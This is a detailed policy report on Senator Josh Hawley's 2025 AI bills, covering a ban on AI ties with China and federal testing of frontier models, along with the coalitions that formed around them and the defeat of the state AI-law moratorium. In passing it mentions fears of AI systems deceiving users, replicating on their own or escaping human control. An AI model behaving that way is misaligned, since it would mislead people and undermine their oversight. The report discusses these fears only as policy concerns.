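# The populist right in the US Senate: cutting AI ties with China and testing frontier AI models

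## Three motives for restricting AI, and how a Senate coalition can be tested

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced two bills on artificial intelligence in 2025. S. 321, introduced in January, would cut American trade, research and investment ties with China in AI. S. 2938, introduced in September with the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, to submit them to federal testing. Hawley's 2023 lists of principles had included both aims, but in 2025 he put them into separate bills and found different partners for each.

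His programme draws on three separate reasons for restricting AI: hostility to China, hostility to large technology companies, and fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. A senator can hold any one of these without the others. So it matters whether people with different reasons can write and pass a law together, or only unite to block someone else's.

### Republicans who disagree about AI

Hawley belongs to the populist right, Republicans and activists who put workers, families and national sovereignty above free markets and distrust large technology companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) called him a right-wing populist when he first set out his AI proposals. Outside Congress, the loudest populists are Steve Bannon, a podcast host and former chief strategist to President Trump, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The AI policy researcher Jason Hausenloy (2025) divided the camp into religious traditionalists,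 who see building a superhuman mind as close to heresy, and people from places that lost factory work to globalisation, who expect to lose work again to automation.

The tech right, made up of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump, wants nearly the opposite, which is fast AI development with few rules. Prominent members include Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and David Sacks, whom Trump made his AI adviser. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas is an ally. The tech right's quarrel with the populists extends well beyond AI. New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* described disputes over social spending and over visas for skilled foreign workers, which Musk defended and Bannon called a scam. Musk fits the tech right badly in one respect, because he has put the chance of AI "killing everyone" at 10 to 20 percent, as Hausenloy noted.

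China hawks, who sit in both parties, treat China as an adversary and favour restricting trade, technology and research ties with it. Bloomberg Law's *Push for AI Chips Restrictions on China Heats Up in Senate* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of senators introduced a resolution in November 2025 that backed export controls on AI chips and declared American leadership in AI a national imperative. WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance* names the sponsors as the Democrat Chris Coons, the Republican Tom Cotton and one more senator from each party.

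Hausenloy divides the hawks into two groups. Some want to "Accelerate America" by removing permits and regulations so that American laboratories stay ahead. Others want to "Obstruct China" by denying it chips, model weights and know-how, and also want the government to evaluate AI systems for national-security dangers. Hausenloy argued that the more dangerous a hawk thinks advanced AI is in itself, the more obstruction appeals. A hawk who wants to accelerate can therefore side with the tech right against any new domestic rule, while one who wants to obstruct could vote for both of Hawley's bills.

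These are a commentator's categories, and politicians can fit more than one. Hawley, for example, is both a populist and a hawk. Many populists are less hawkish than he is. Hausenloy described them as wary of a new cold war with China, even though they resent the trade policies that moved jobs there. In April 2025 he also thought the populists were dormant in formal policy circles, but events in the Senate that summer made that judgement out of date.

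### What each motive fears, whom it blames and what it wants

One motive for restricting AI is the fear that Beijing will use it to gain military and economic superiority over the United States. People with this motive blame the Chinese Communist Party and any American firm that sells it chips, trains its engineers or pays for its research. The milder remedy is export controls, and the stronger one is decoupling, the deliberate cutting of trade, investment and research links. Hawley wants decoupling. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), which announced S. 321, he spoke of "cutting China off from American ingenuity". In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, former National Security Council official David Feith (2026) argued for export controls as a way to preserve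 American advantages. This motive is no reason to regulate an American company that does no business with China.

Hostility to Big Tech starts from social media. At a September 2023 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), Hawley said Congress had "basically outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world", with ruinous results for children. He pressed Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, to raise the minimum age for its chatbot above 13, and told him, "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig." Smith also predicted that AI would replace some jobs, including taking orders at a drive-through, and Hawley answered that this is often a young person's first job. This motive concerns ordinary harms that American corporations do to children, wages, privacy and creative work.

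The remedy that follows is to give injured people power over the company, above all the right to sue. In July 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill that would let creators sue companies that had used their copyrighted work to train AI. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley accused AI companies of "robbing the American people blind". But a lawsuit comes after the injury, so it is a poor remedy for a disaster that nobody could compensate.

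The catastrophe motive is the wish to prevent mass harm, caused either by people misusing a powerful model or by humans losing control of one. People with this motive blame developers who release systems whose abilities they cannot predict, and the competition that pushes those developers to move quickly. They want the government to check a model before its release, through a licence or through mandatory evaluation, a legal duty to submit models or information about them for testing. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), from the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, warned of catastrophic risks within three to ten years. The group wanted a licensing body to examine whether a model could write malware, design bioweapons or replicate on its own.

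Many people in the industry rejected the premise. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, told the September 2023 hearing that uncontrollable general AI was "science fiction, not reality". Blumenthal replied that science fiction "has a way of coming true".

People can also support the same measure for incompatible reasons. The Center for AI Policy supported export controls against China, as a hawk might, but it did so because it thought that if breakthroughs stayed in a few American laboratories, those laboratories could talk to each other and avoid a reckless race. In the same document, it called for a "Global AI Security Forum" and warned that a country charging ahead alone could lose the race "to AI itself". A hawk who wants to accelerate American AI development would support the export controls but reject the rest of the Center's position.

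### The Hawley–Blumenthal framework of September 2023

Hawley was already combining the motives two years before his 2025 bills. *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) lists the five principles he published on 7 June 2023: a right to sue over harm from AI models, penalties for taking personal data without consent, age limits, a block on moving AI technology to and from China, and a licence for anyone working on generative models.

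Three months later he and Blumenthal issued a joint plan, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. They led the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as the senior Republican. The text from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal has five planks:

- Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of incidents. The body could audit them.
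- Companies would be liable for harm, through the oversight body and through private lawsuits. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post, does not cover AI.
- Congress would use export controls, sanctions and other limits to restrict transfers of advanced models, hardware and related equipment to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights.
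- Developers would disclose essential information about training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. Users would learn when they were dealing with an AI system, and providers would mark deepfakes. A public database would record serious incidents.
- People would have control over their personal data and a right to human review of adverse decisions that AI made about them. Strict limits would apply to generative AI for children.

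The joint September text from Hawley, a populist Republican, and Blumenthal, a liberal Democrat, combined licensing of advanced models with limits on transfers to China. It was softer than Hawley's June principles, which would have stopped imports of Chinese AI technology as well as American help to China. The September text covered only outward transfers, and it applied to Russia and others as well as China. The import ban returned in S. 321. Licensing also narrowed, from all work on generative models to only the most capable and riskiest models. Some of this is normal compromise, and it suggests that it was on China that Hawley wanted more than Blumenthal did.

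The hearing on 12 September showed that the China motive and the Big Tech motive can apply to the same company. Hawley asked Smith whether Microsoft, which had research centres in Beijing and Shanghai, needed to be "decoupling". Smith said that China brought in 1.5 percent of the company's revenue, and Hawley answered that it could then afford to leave. Smith countered that if General Motors operates in China, its trade secrets are safer in an American company's data centre than in a Chinese one. Hawley wanted General Motors to build its cars at home with American workers instead. Only the Big Tech motive would apply to a company with no Chinese business.

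The licensing proposal was less settled than it looked. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether a company would need a licence to train a model, to sell access to it or to deploy it. Smith thought mostly to deploy it, as aviation regulators certify an aircraft before an airline flies it, but he conceded that the answer might vary. He also warned against making the licence so demanding that only a few big companies could get one, an outcome that opponents of Big Tech should want to avoid. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, doubted that senators knew enough to write a bill "that looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and expected "baby steps".

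Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. A year after the launch, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as proposed but not enacted.

### From a proposal to a law

A framework must be turned into a bill before it can become law. The senator who introduces a bill is its sponsor, and colleagues who sign on are cosponsors. Cosponsoring commits a senator to little, but it is public, and support from both parties helps attract more cosponsors. For example, Blumenthal and the Alabama Republican Katie Britt joined Hawley at the start on the GUARD Act, a bill on AI chatbots and children, and the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* announced later additions.

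The Senate then refers the bill to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair decides whether it gets a vote there, and most bills never do. The choice of committee therefore affects a bill's chances as much as its merits do. Hawley understood this in 2023, when he told Axios that any AI legislation would need to go through the Judiciary Committee, where he was a member and Blumenthal was an ally.

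A Senate bill needs only a majority to pass, but opponents can prolong debate, and in 2025 ending it took the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Republicans held 53 seats, so even if they all voted together, they needed seven votes from outside the party. Certain budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote threshold under a procedure called reconciliation.

Sponsors who cannot get floor time often try to attach their text to a bill that Congress is almost sure to pass, usually the yearly defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Even mild measures with industry support can be left out. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that sponsors were trying again with the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill on AI research and standards that cleared the Commerce Committee in 2024 but did not make it into that year's defence bill. Measures against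 China fit a defence bill more naturally than rules on children's chatbots or lawsuits over copyright, which have no such obvious link to defence. Giovanni Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

### Blocking, enacting and the tests of a coalition

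These rules make it easier to stop a bill than to pass one. Forty-one senators can hold up an ordinary bill, and sometimes one committee chair can. A blocking coalition can stop a measure without agreeing on what should replace it, while an enacting coalition agrees on a text and has the votes to pass it.

Both kinds of coalition appeared in 2025. Trump's budget bill for a time contained a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, by the journalist Nicky Woolf, describes opposition that stretched from the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey to Bannon and 17 Republican governors. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to one. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, objected on states' rights grounds. Angela Paxton, a Republican in the Texas senate, wanted to save a child-protection law that Texas had just passed.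 Neither objection implies support for any particular federal law. The Take It Down Act, by contrast, passed the same year with support from both parties because its backers had agreed on a specific measure against non-consensual deepfakes.

One sign of a coalition is that people with different motives sponsor the same text. The 2023 framework is partial evidence of this, since a populist and a liberal endorsed the same list of principles. But a bill would be a stronger test, because it has to settle the hard definitions that the principles left for later, as Ossoff's questions showed.

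Voting together is better evidence of a coalition, provided the outcome was in doubt. A lopsided vote such as 99 to 1 can include senators who switched sides after seeing they had lost. There was never a vote of any kind on the framework.

Another test is whether the members hold together when their position could lose them the president's favour, a donor or an election. In 2023 that risk was low. Smith called the framework "a very strong and positive step", although it would have licensed his company. By August 2025, Woolf reported, Meta, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and others had pledged $200 million to political groups that would target AI sceptics in the 2026 elections. A Republican who backed testing or liability after that date was taking a risk that nobody took in 2023.

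Whether the members agree on a remedy or only on an opponent is the hardest question to judge, because one bill can serve several purposes. When Hawley introduced S. 2938, Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) quoted him on national security, civil liberties and "labor protections". In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Chris MacKenzie, writing for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, presented the same bill as a way to test for weaponization and loss of control. Both men can support the bill as it stands. An amendment that kept the tests for bioweapons and dropped the protections for workers, or the reverse, would force them to choose between these purposes.

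## The January 2025 bill to cut AI ties with China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) describes R1 as on a par with o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. DeepSeek claimed to have built R1 with inferior chips and a fraction of OpenAI's budget. It also published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone could download R1 and run it on their own computer. American technology shares fell sharply after the release.

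Days later, on 29 January, Hawley introduced S. 321. His office's announcement presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek and called R1 a "data-harvesting" model. But the bill goes far beyond one company, and its wording is loose enough to cover most software.

### Three bans and their penalties

The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) contains bans on trade, research and investment.

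The trade ban would begin 180 days after the bill became law. It would prohibit anyone from importing AI technology or intellectual property that originated in China, or exporting AI technology or intellectual property to China. The export ban would also cover shipments through a third country and transfers between parties inside China. The Secretary of Commerce would have 90 days from enactment to write the detailed rules.

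The research ban would add a new chapter 124 to the federal criminal code. It applies to any "United States person", which covers citizens, permanent residents, and American companies, universities and research institutions. They could not intentionally do AI research or development inside China. They also could not do it for or with a Chinese "entity of concern", or with a Chinese national who works for one. Another clause forbids them to transfer information about AI research to or from China or such an entity. The ban would apply as soon as the bill became law. Microsoft, which Hawley had told in 2023 that it could afford to leave China, would have to stop its AI research there at once.

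The investment ban would start a year after enactment. Americans could not knowingly hold or manage an interest in certain Chinese entities, or lend them money. To fall under the ban, an entity must do AI research or make products that incorporate AI. It must also help the Chinese military use civilian technology, help develop surveillance, or be "implicated in human rights abuses". Hawley's announcement described this as a ban on investing in Chinese AI development, which leaves out the second condition.

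The penalties differ a good deal:

| Ban | Starts | Maximum criminal penalty | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 180 days after enactment | For willful violations, a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison | $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Research | On enactment | A fine of $100 million for organisations or $1 million for individuals, with no prison term | The same sums again, plus punitive damages, triple damages and triple legal costs |
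| Investment | One year after enactment | For willful violations, a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison | $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

S. 321 takes its trade penalties from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its investment penalties from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. The table shows the civil penalties as written in the two statutes, before adjustment for inflation.

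Anyone who broke the research ban would also lose every federal licence, contract, grant and public benefit, and could not receive federal financial assistance for five years. For a research university, the lost grants could easily cost more than the fine.

The research ban would also add the new offence to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law. The government can deport a permanent resident convicted of an aggravated felony, and the conviction rules out most of the usual ways to stay. A green-card holder who worked on a forbidden project would therefore risk deportation, while an American citizen on the same project would not, even though neither could go to prison under the research chapter itself.

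### How far the definitions reach

Most of the bill's breadth comes from its definitions. The bill starts with an existing legal definition of artificial intelligence and adds a long list of its own, which ends with any automated system, software or process that uses computation to "determine outcomes", collect data or "otherwise interact with humans". Gupta and Reddie pointed out that this covers search engines, weather forecasts and, read literally, all software.

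The trade ban is broader still, covering any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Technology includes chips, memory, hard drives, operating systems and cloud services made to run AI. Intellectual property includes patents, trademarks, trade secrets and any work under American copyright. A statistics textbook by a professor in Shanghai would seem to be covered, because somebody could train a model on it. The bill has no exception for textbooks, though Hawley probably did not intend to ban their import.

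The bill treats every university organised under Chinese law as an entity of concern, whether or not it works with the military. It does the same for every Chinese research laboratory, every company with its headquarters or main place of business in China, and every arm of the Chinese government or Communist Party. China here includes Hong Kong and Macau. A company from another country also counts if its shares trade mainly on a Chinese exchange, which would include Hong Kong's.

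Some of the drafting is careless. The bill refers to a "tenor processing unit" where it means a tensor processing unit, a type of AI chip. One clause points to the wrong section for the definition of AI. The investment ban relies on a definition of "Chinese entity of concern", but the research chapter defines only "entity of concern". A court could probably correct these mistakes, but it would have more trouble with "importation", which the bill never defines.

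### A download, a research paper and a fund

R1's weights are AI technology from China, so an American programmer who downloaded them from DeepSeek after the trade ban began would violate it if downloading counts as importing. Importing usually means bringing goods into a country, but the bill applies the word to software and intellectual property, which suggests that Hawley meant to include electronic transfers. 404 Media interpreted the bill that way in *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*, reporting that someone who knowingly downloaded the model could face 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine or both.

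That is the maximum for a willful violation, which in criminal law usually means that the person knew the conduct was illegal. The civil penalty doesn't require willfulness, so a programmer who had never heard of the law could still have to pay it. The research ban might also apply, because it forbids Americans to transfer information relating to AI research directly from an entity of concern, such as DeepSeek. Futurism combined the two sets of penalties when it warned importers of prison and fines of up to $100 million for companies, but the $100 million fine applies only to violations of the research ban.

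Small changes to the facts make the answer harder to predict. If an American company already hosts a copy of R1 on a server in Virginia, a user who downloads it from there brings nothing across a border. If an American laboratory has retrained R1 and published the result, it is unclear whether the new model still counts as "developed or produced" in China. The trade ban covers import, not possession or use, so a person who downloaded R1 before the deadline could apparently keep running it.

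The research paper is a clearer case. An American professor and a colleague at Tsinghua University in Beijing want to write a paper on how to stop AI models from deceiving their users. Tsinghua is an entity of concern, and the professor would be collaborating with it. The bill has no exemption for safety research, unpaid work or results intended for publication, so it would also block scientific cooperation on AI risk. The professor could be fined up to $1 million and lose federal grants. The American university could be liable for up to $100 million if it intentionally took part or helped.

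Emailing a draft to Beijing could count as a separate violation of the clause on transferring research. It might also count as exporting intellectual property that could contribute to AI capabilities, in which case the trade ban's prison term could apply. The research chapter sets only fines for the offence, and it is uncertain whether a prosecutor could use the trade ban to add prison, but nothing in the text rules it out.

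The bill's effect on Chinese students at American universities is less certain. The ban covers Chinese nationals only if they work for an entity of concern or on its behalf, but Gupta and Reddie noted that many doctoral students are still finishing papers with the university they came from. Their American supervisors would have to find out about every such tie, and the bill does not specify how much help would make an American university guilty of aiding and abetting.

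The investment ban could affect an American index fund that owns shares in Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Tencent does AI research, so it meets the ban's first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on its links to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses. The Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but S. 321 does not refer to that list or create its own. The fund would have to judge for itself whether Tencent meets the second condition, and a mistake could lead to prison.

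The word "knowingly" gives the fund some protection, but how much is unclear. The bill might apply if the manager knows only that the fund owns Tencent shares, or the manager might also have to know about Tencent's military links. The bill sets no minimum stake. It covers derivatives that track a company's returns and interests held "through any chain of ownership", which appears to include savers who own units in the fund.

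Congress addressed these problems more carefully later that year in the COINS Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The act bans some American investments in Chinese AI, semiconductors and a few other technologies, and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others, according to Mondaq's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime*. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) noted that the act exempts very small transactions, lets investors ask the government for non-binding advice beforehand, and allows the Treasury to publish a database of the companies it covers.

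### Hawley's case against American companies

Hawley argued that American money, data and expertise were building up a rival. He said in his announcement that every dollar and every gigabyte that reached Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States". He wanted to end what he called "the subsidization of CCP [Chinese Communist Party] innovation". He saw American companies as part of the problem because they supplied China with what it needed. Latin Times quoted him asking why the country was letting "American tech giants like Microsoft" help to develop DeepSeek and other Chinese AI, which he called "insane".

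The general claim has some merit. Gupta and Reddie credited Microsoft's AI laboratory in China with the Swin Transformer, an influential image-recognition model that won a best-paper award. They counted this as an American gain because Microsoft owns the intellectual property. A China hawk could see the same laboratory as an American company training Chinese engineers. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is over which effect is larger.

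The claim about DeepSeek is weaker. At the time, Gupta and Reddie described suspicions that DeepSeek had taken things from American companies. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models, and the US government was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek had more advanced chips than it admitted. Neither suspicion involves Microsoft or any other American company choosing to help DeepSeek.

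Sarah Wynn-Williams accused Meta of exactly that on 9 April 2025, ten weeks after Hawley introduced the bill. She was testifying at a hearing he chaired of the Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. She had been director of global public policy at the company, then called Facebook, until it fired her in 2017. She had just published a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta had obtained an arbitration order that barred her from promoting it, and her lawyers said the company was threatening her with a $50,000 penalty for each disparaging remark.

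Wynn-Williams told the senators that she had watched Meta work "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party to build censorship tools (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). She also said that Meta had briefed Chinese officials on American AI work to grow its business in China (PBS, *Former Facebook exec tells Senate committee company undermined national security with China*, 2025), and that this business was worth $18 billion (Ortutay, *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China*, 2025). China blocks Facebook, but Chinese advertisers pay Meta billions of dollars a year (eWeek). Meta said that her claims were false (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties*, 2025).

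Her allegations about the briefings and the work on censorship tools are stronger than her allegation that Llama, Meta's AI model, helped DeepSeek. She was at the company when she says the briefings and the censorship work took place, so she could speak about them as a witness. Meta first released Llama in 2023, six years after she left. Later versions were free for almost anyone to download, so DeepSeek could have used them without special help from Meta. Even such open releases would be a problem under S. 321, because a Chinese company's download could count as an export.

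The hearing let senators connect their anger at Meta with their fear of China by blaming both the harm to children and the alleged help to Beijing on the company's willingness to do anything for money. Hawley said that Meta's concessions were "All for profits in China", according to *Hawley Hosts Facebook Whistleblower, Exposes Company's Stunning Complicity with China* (2025), from his office. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, compared Meta to the tobacco companies and moved from teenagers' mental health to repression in China within a few sentences. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the full Judiciary Committee, said that China had not needed to infiltrate the company because "Facebook went to China". Blumenthal accused Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, of having "sold out America to China".

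Blumenthal also said that Meta had spent millions of dollars on lobbying to argue that antitrust and AI rules would harm national security. The tech right usually opposes regulation on similar grounds, arguing that domestic rules help China win. A company that had helped China could hardly make that argument, so the allegations were useful even to senators who cared mainly about regulating Meta.

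But the senators favored different remedies. In their opening statements, Durbin called for repealing Section 230, Blumenthal promoted a bill on children's safety online, and Grassley spoke of protecting AI whistleblowers. None of the three mentioned S. 321, and none has cosponsored it. Hawley turned to investigation. The next day he wrote to Zuckerberg, asking him to testify at a second hearing (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025). In July 2026 he wrote to him again to demand Meta's documents on its arbitration against Wynn-Williams, and the subcommittee's investigation was continuing (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, 2026).

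### The objections

Gupta and Reddie published the most detailed critique of the bill in Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication, on 10 February 2025. Both work at the University of California, Berkeley. Gupta also held a post at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, and advised the FBI on AI. They accepted that China's military use of AI was a legitimate concern but argued that the bill would damage American AI in trying to address it.

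Their main worry was open-source software, which anyone may use and improve. Programmers around the world build AI with shared tools such as PyTorch, for training neural networks, and NumPy, for numerical calculation. Chinese engineers have contributed code to both. Gupta and Reddie doubted that an American company could comply with the import ban, since it would have to identify every Chinese contribution in every tool it used. The government has required inventories of software components since 2021 but still struggles to trace where code comes from.

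The export ban creates the opposite problem. If an American researcher posts code publicly and a Chinese university downloads it, Gupta and Reddie thought the researcher would have made an illegal export. A large company might be able to screen who downloads its code, but a start-up or a lone academic could not. For decades American policy has exempted basic research from export controls when scientists intend to share it widely, but S. 321 contains no such exemption. The Commerce Department might be able to restore one in its rules, but researchers would then be relying on the agency's goodwill instead of an established policy.

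They also argued that isolation would push China to build its own tools. Chinese engineers were already developing MindSpore, an alternative to PyTorch that works especially well with chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If those engineers had put that effort into PyTorch, Americans would have benefited too. A former Republican congressman used a similar argument against chip controls in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he had voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and he thought the American satellite industry suffered as a result.

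Gupta and Reddie reported that 19 percent of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10 percent of Chinese ones have an American co-author. They inferred that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse, but because each joint paper counts once for each country, the gap means only that China publishes nearly twice as many AI papers in total. By these figures, a ban on joint research would still disrupt a larger share of American research than of Chinese research.

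They also read the investment ban too broadly. It applies only to Chinese entities with a military, surveillance or human-rights link, but they wrote as though it covered every Chinese entity that does AI research, and they warned that it would shut down American companies' laboratories in China. The research ban would still force those laboratories to stop their AI work.

The bill would also be hard to enforce. The Commerce and Justice Departments have only small teams in technology centres such as Silicon Valley, and the government was short of people who understood AI even before the administration began to cut staff. Because the law would cover nearly all software and few officials could police it, prosecutors would be left to choose whom to pursue. Gupta and Reddie did not draw this conclusion about prosecutors, but it follows from their points about the law's breadth and the shortage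 of staff.

Others objected on grounds of liberty. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told 404 Media that the bill threatened "potentially ruinous penalties for AI researchers and users alike" and put free scientific inquiry at risk. Ben Brooks, an AI researcher at Harvard, called it "easily the most aggressive legislative action on AI", according to Futurism.

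Hawley's announcement came before these criticisms, but its reasoning contains an answer to some of them. If everything that reaches Chinese AI will eventually work against the United States, losing some co-authors and free code is acceptable. This argument is most persuasive for exports, which do carry American knowledge to China, and much less so for imports. A copy of R1 on an American's own computer sends neither money nor data to Beijing, and banning it would deny Americans a model that everyone else could still use. Hawley's worry about data applies to DeepSeek's own app, which does send users' words to the company, but he could have addressed that with a far narrower bill.

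### What became of the bill

S. 321 has no cosponsors. In July 2026, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) listed one Republican sponsor and no amendments. In September, Modern Action still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee, which happened the day Hawley introduced it. Hawley sits on that committee, but the bill has not had a vote. Gupta and Reddie predicted that Congress was unlikely to pass it without heavy changes. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

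Senators of both parties were much more willing to restrict chips, which only a few companies make and the Commerce Department already licenses. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, to give American buyers first claim on advanced AI chips. Negotiators later dropped it from the NDAA amid White House opposition, Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reported. The Senate's next defence bill included three more measures with sponsors from both parties, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Pressure grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted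 in November 2026 to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies, Lau and colleagues reported. She had been an executive at a Singapore company suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied for his return. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both backed chip limits in the defence bill. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he denied selling restricted chips to anyone he thought would divert them, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). Shortly before the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval the three measures needed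 to enter the final NDAA, which Congress had yet to vote on, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

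## The defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws

While S. 321 sat in committee, Hawley joined a much larger group that wanted to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws. States had legislated where Congress had not. By the summer of 2025, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and almost 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

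### A ban on state laws in a budget bill

The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws, including existing ones, for ten years. Congress usually replaces the state laws it preempts with a federal law, but the moratorium included no federal rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea in 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). House Republicans put it into Trump's budget bill, which passed the House in May 2025. Opposition grew much stronger after that vote. Greene, who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it, Woolf reported.

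The budget bill suited the moratorium's supporters because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules limit such bills to taxes and spending, and a ban on state laws is neither. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants, so states that wanted the money could not regulate AI. The version his committee released on 5 June applied to $500 million in new grants. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a later version still threatened states' funding from the whole $42 billion programme, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Senate parliamentarian, who decides whether provisions meet the budget rules, allowed Cruz's text. But the threat to these popular grants gave some Republicans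 another reason to object, as Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported.

The moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

### The revolt on the right

Hawley said early on that the provision "better be out", according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Republican senators Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also opposed it, and 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove it. Greene refused to vote for "the development of Skynet", the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, if it meant "destroying federalism".

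Bannon used his podcast to campaign against the moratorium. One of his guests, the conservative activist Mike Davis, called it an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" and urged viewers to phone their senators. Davis said he also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. They praised the budget bill and Trump's plans for American dominance in AI, and objected only to losing the power to protect their citizens. Their letter gave Republican senators a way to oppose the moratorium while staying loyal to the president's main bill.

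The opponents did not all want to save the same laws. The last column of this table is an inference from their stated reasons and later conduct.

| Opponents | What they wanted to protect | What Congress could offer them instead |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn, Angela Paxton, children's safety groups | State laws on children's safety and, for Blackburn, on artists' voices and likenesses | Equally strong federal laws |
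| The 17 governors, many state lawmakers | The states' power to make their own laws | Very little, since any preemption reduces that power |
| Bannon and Davis | Some public control over large technology companies | Federal rules that bind those companies |
| Union leaders, some Republican senators | Jobs | Federal protection for workers |
| AI safety groups | Room for states to regulate the most dangerous models, along with other safeguards | Federal rules for frontier models |

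In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee named the laws she had in mind: Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices; Arkansas's protections against sexual deepfakes; and a North Dakota ban on stalking people with AI-powered robots.

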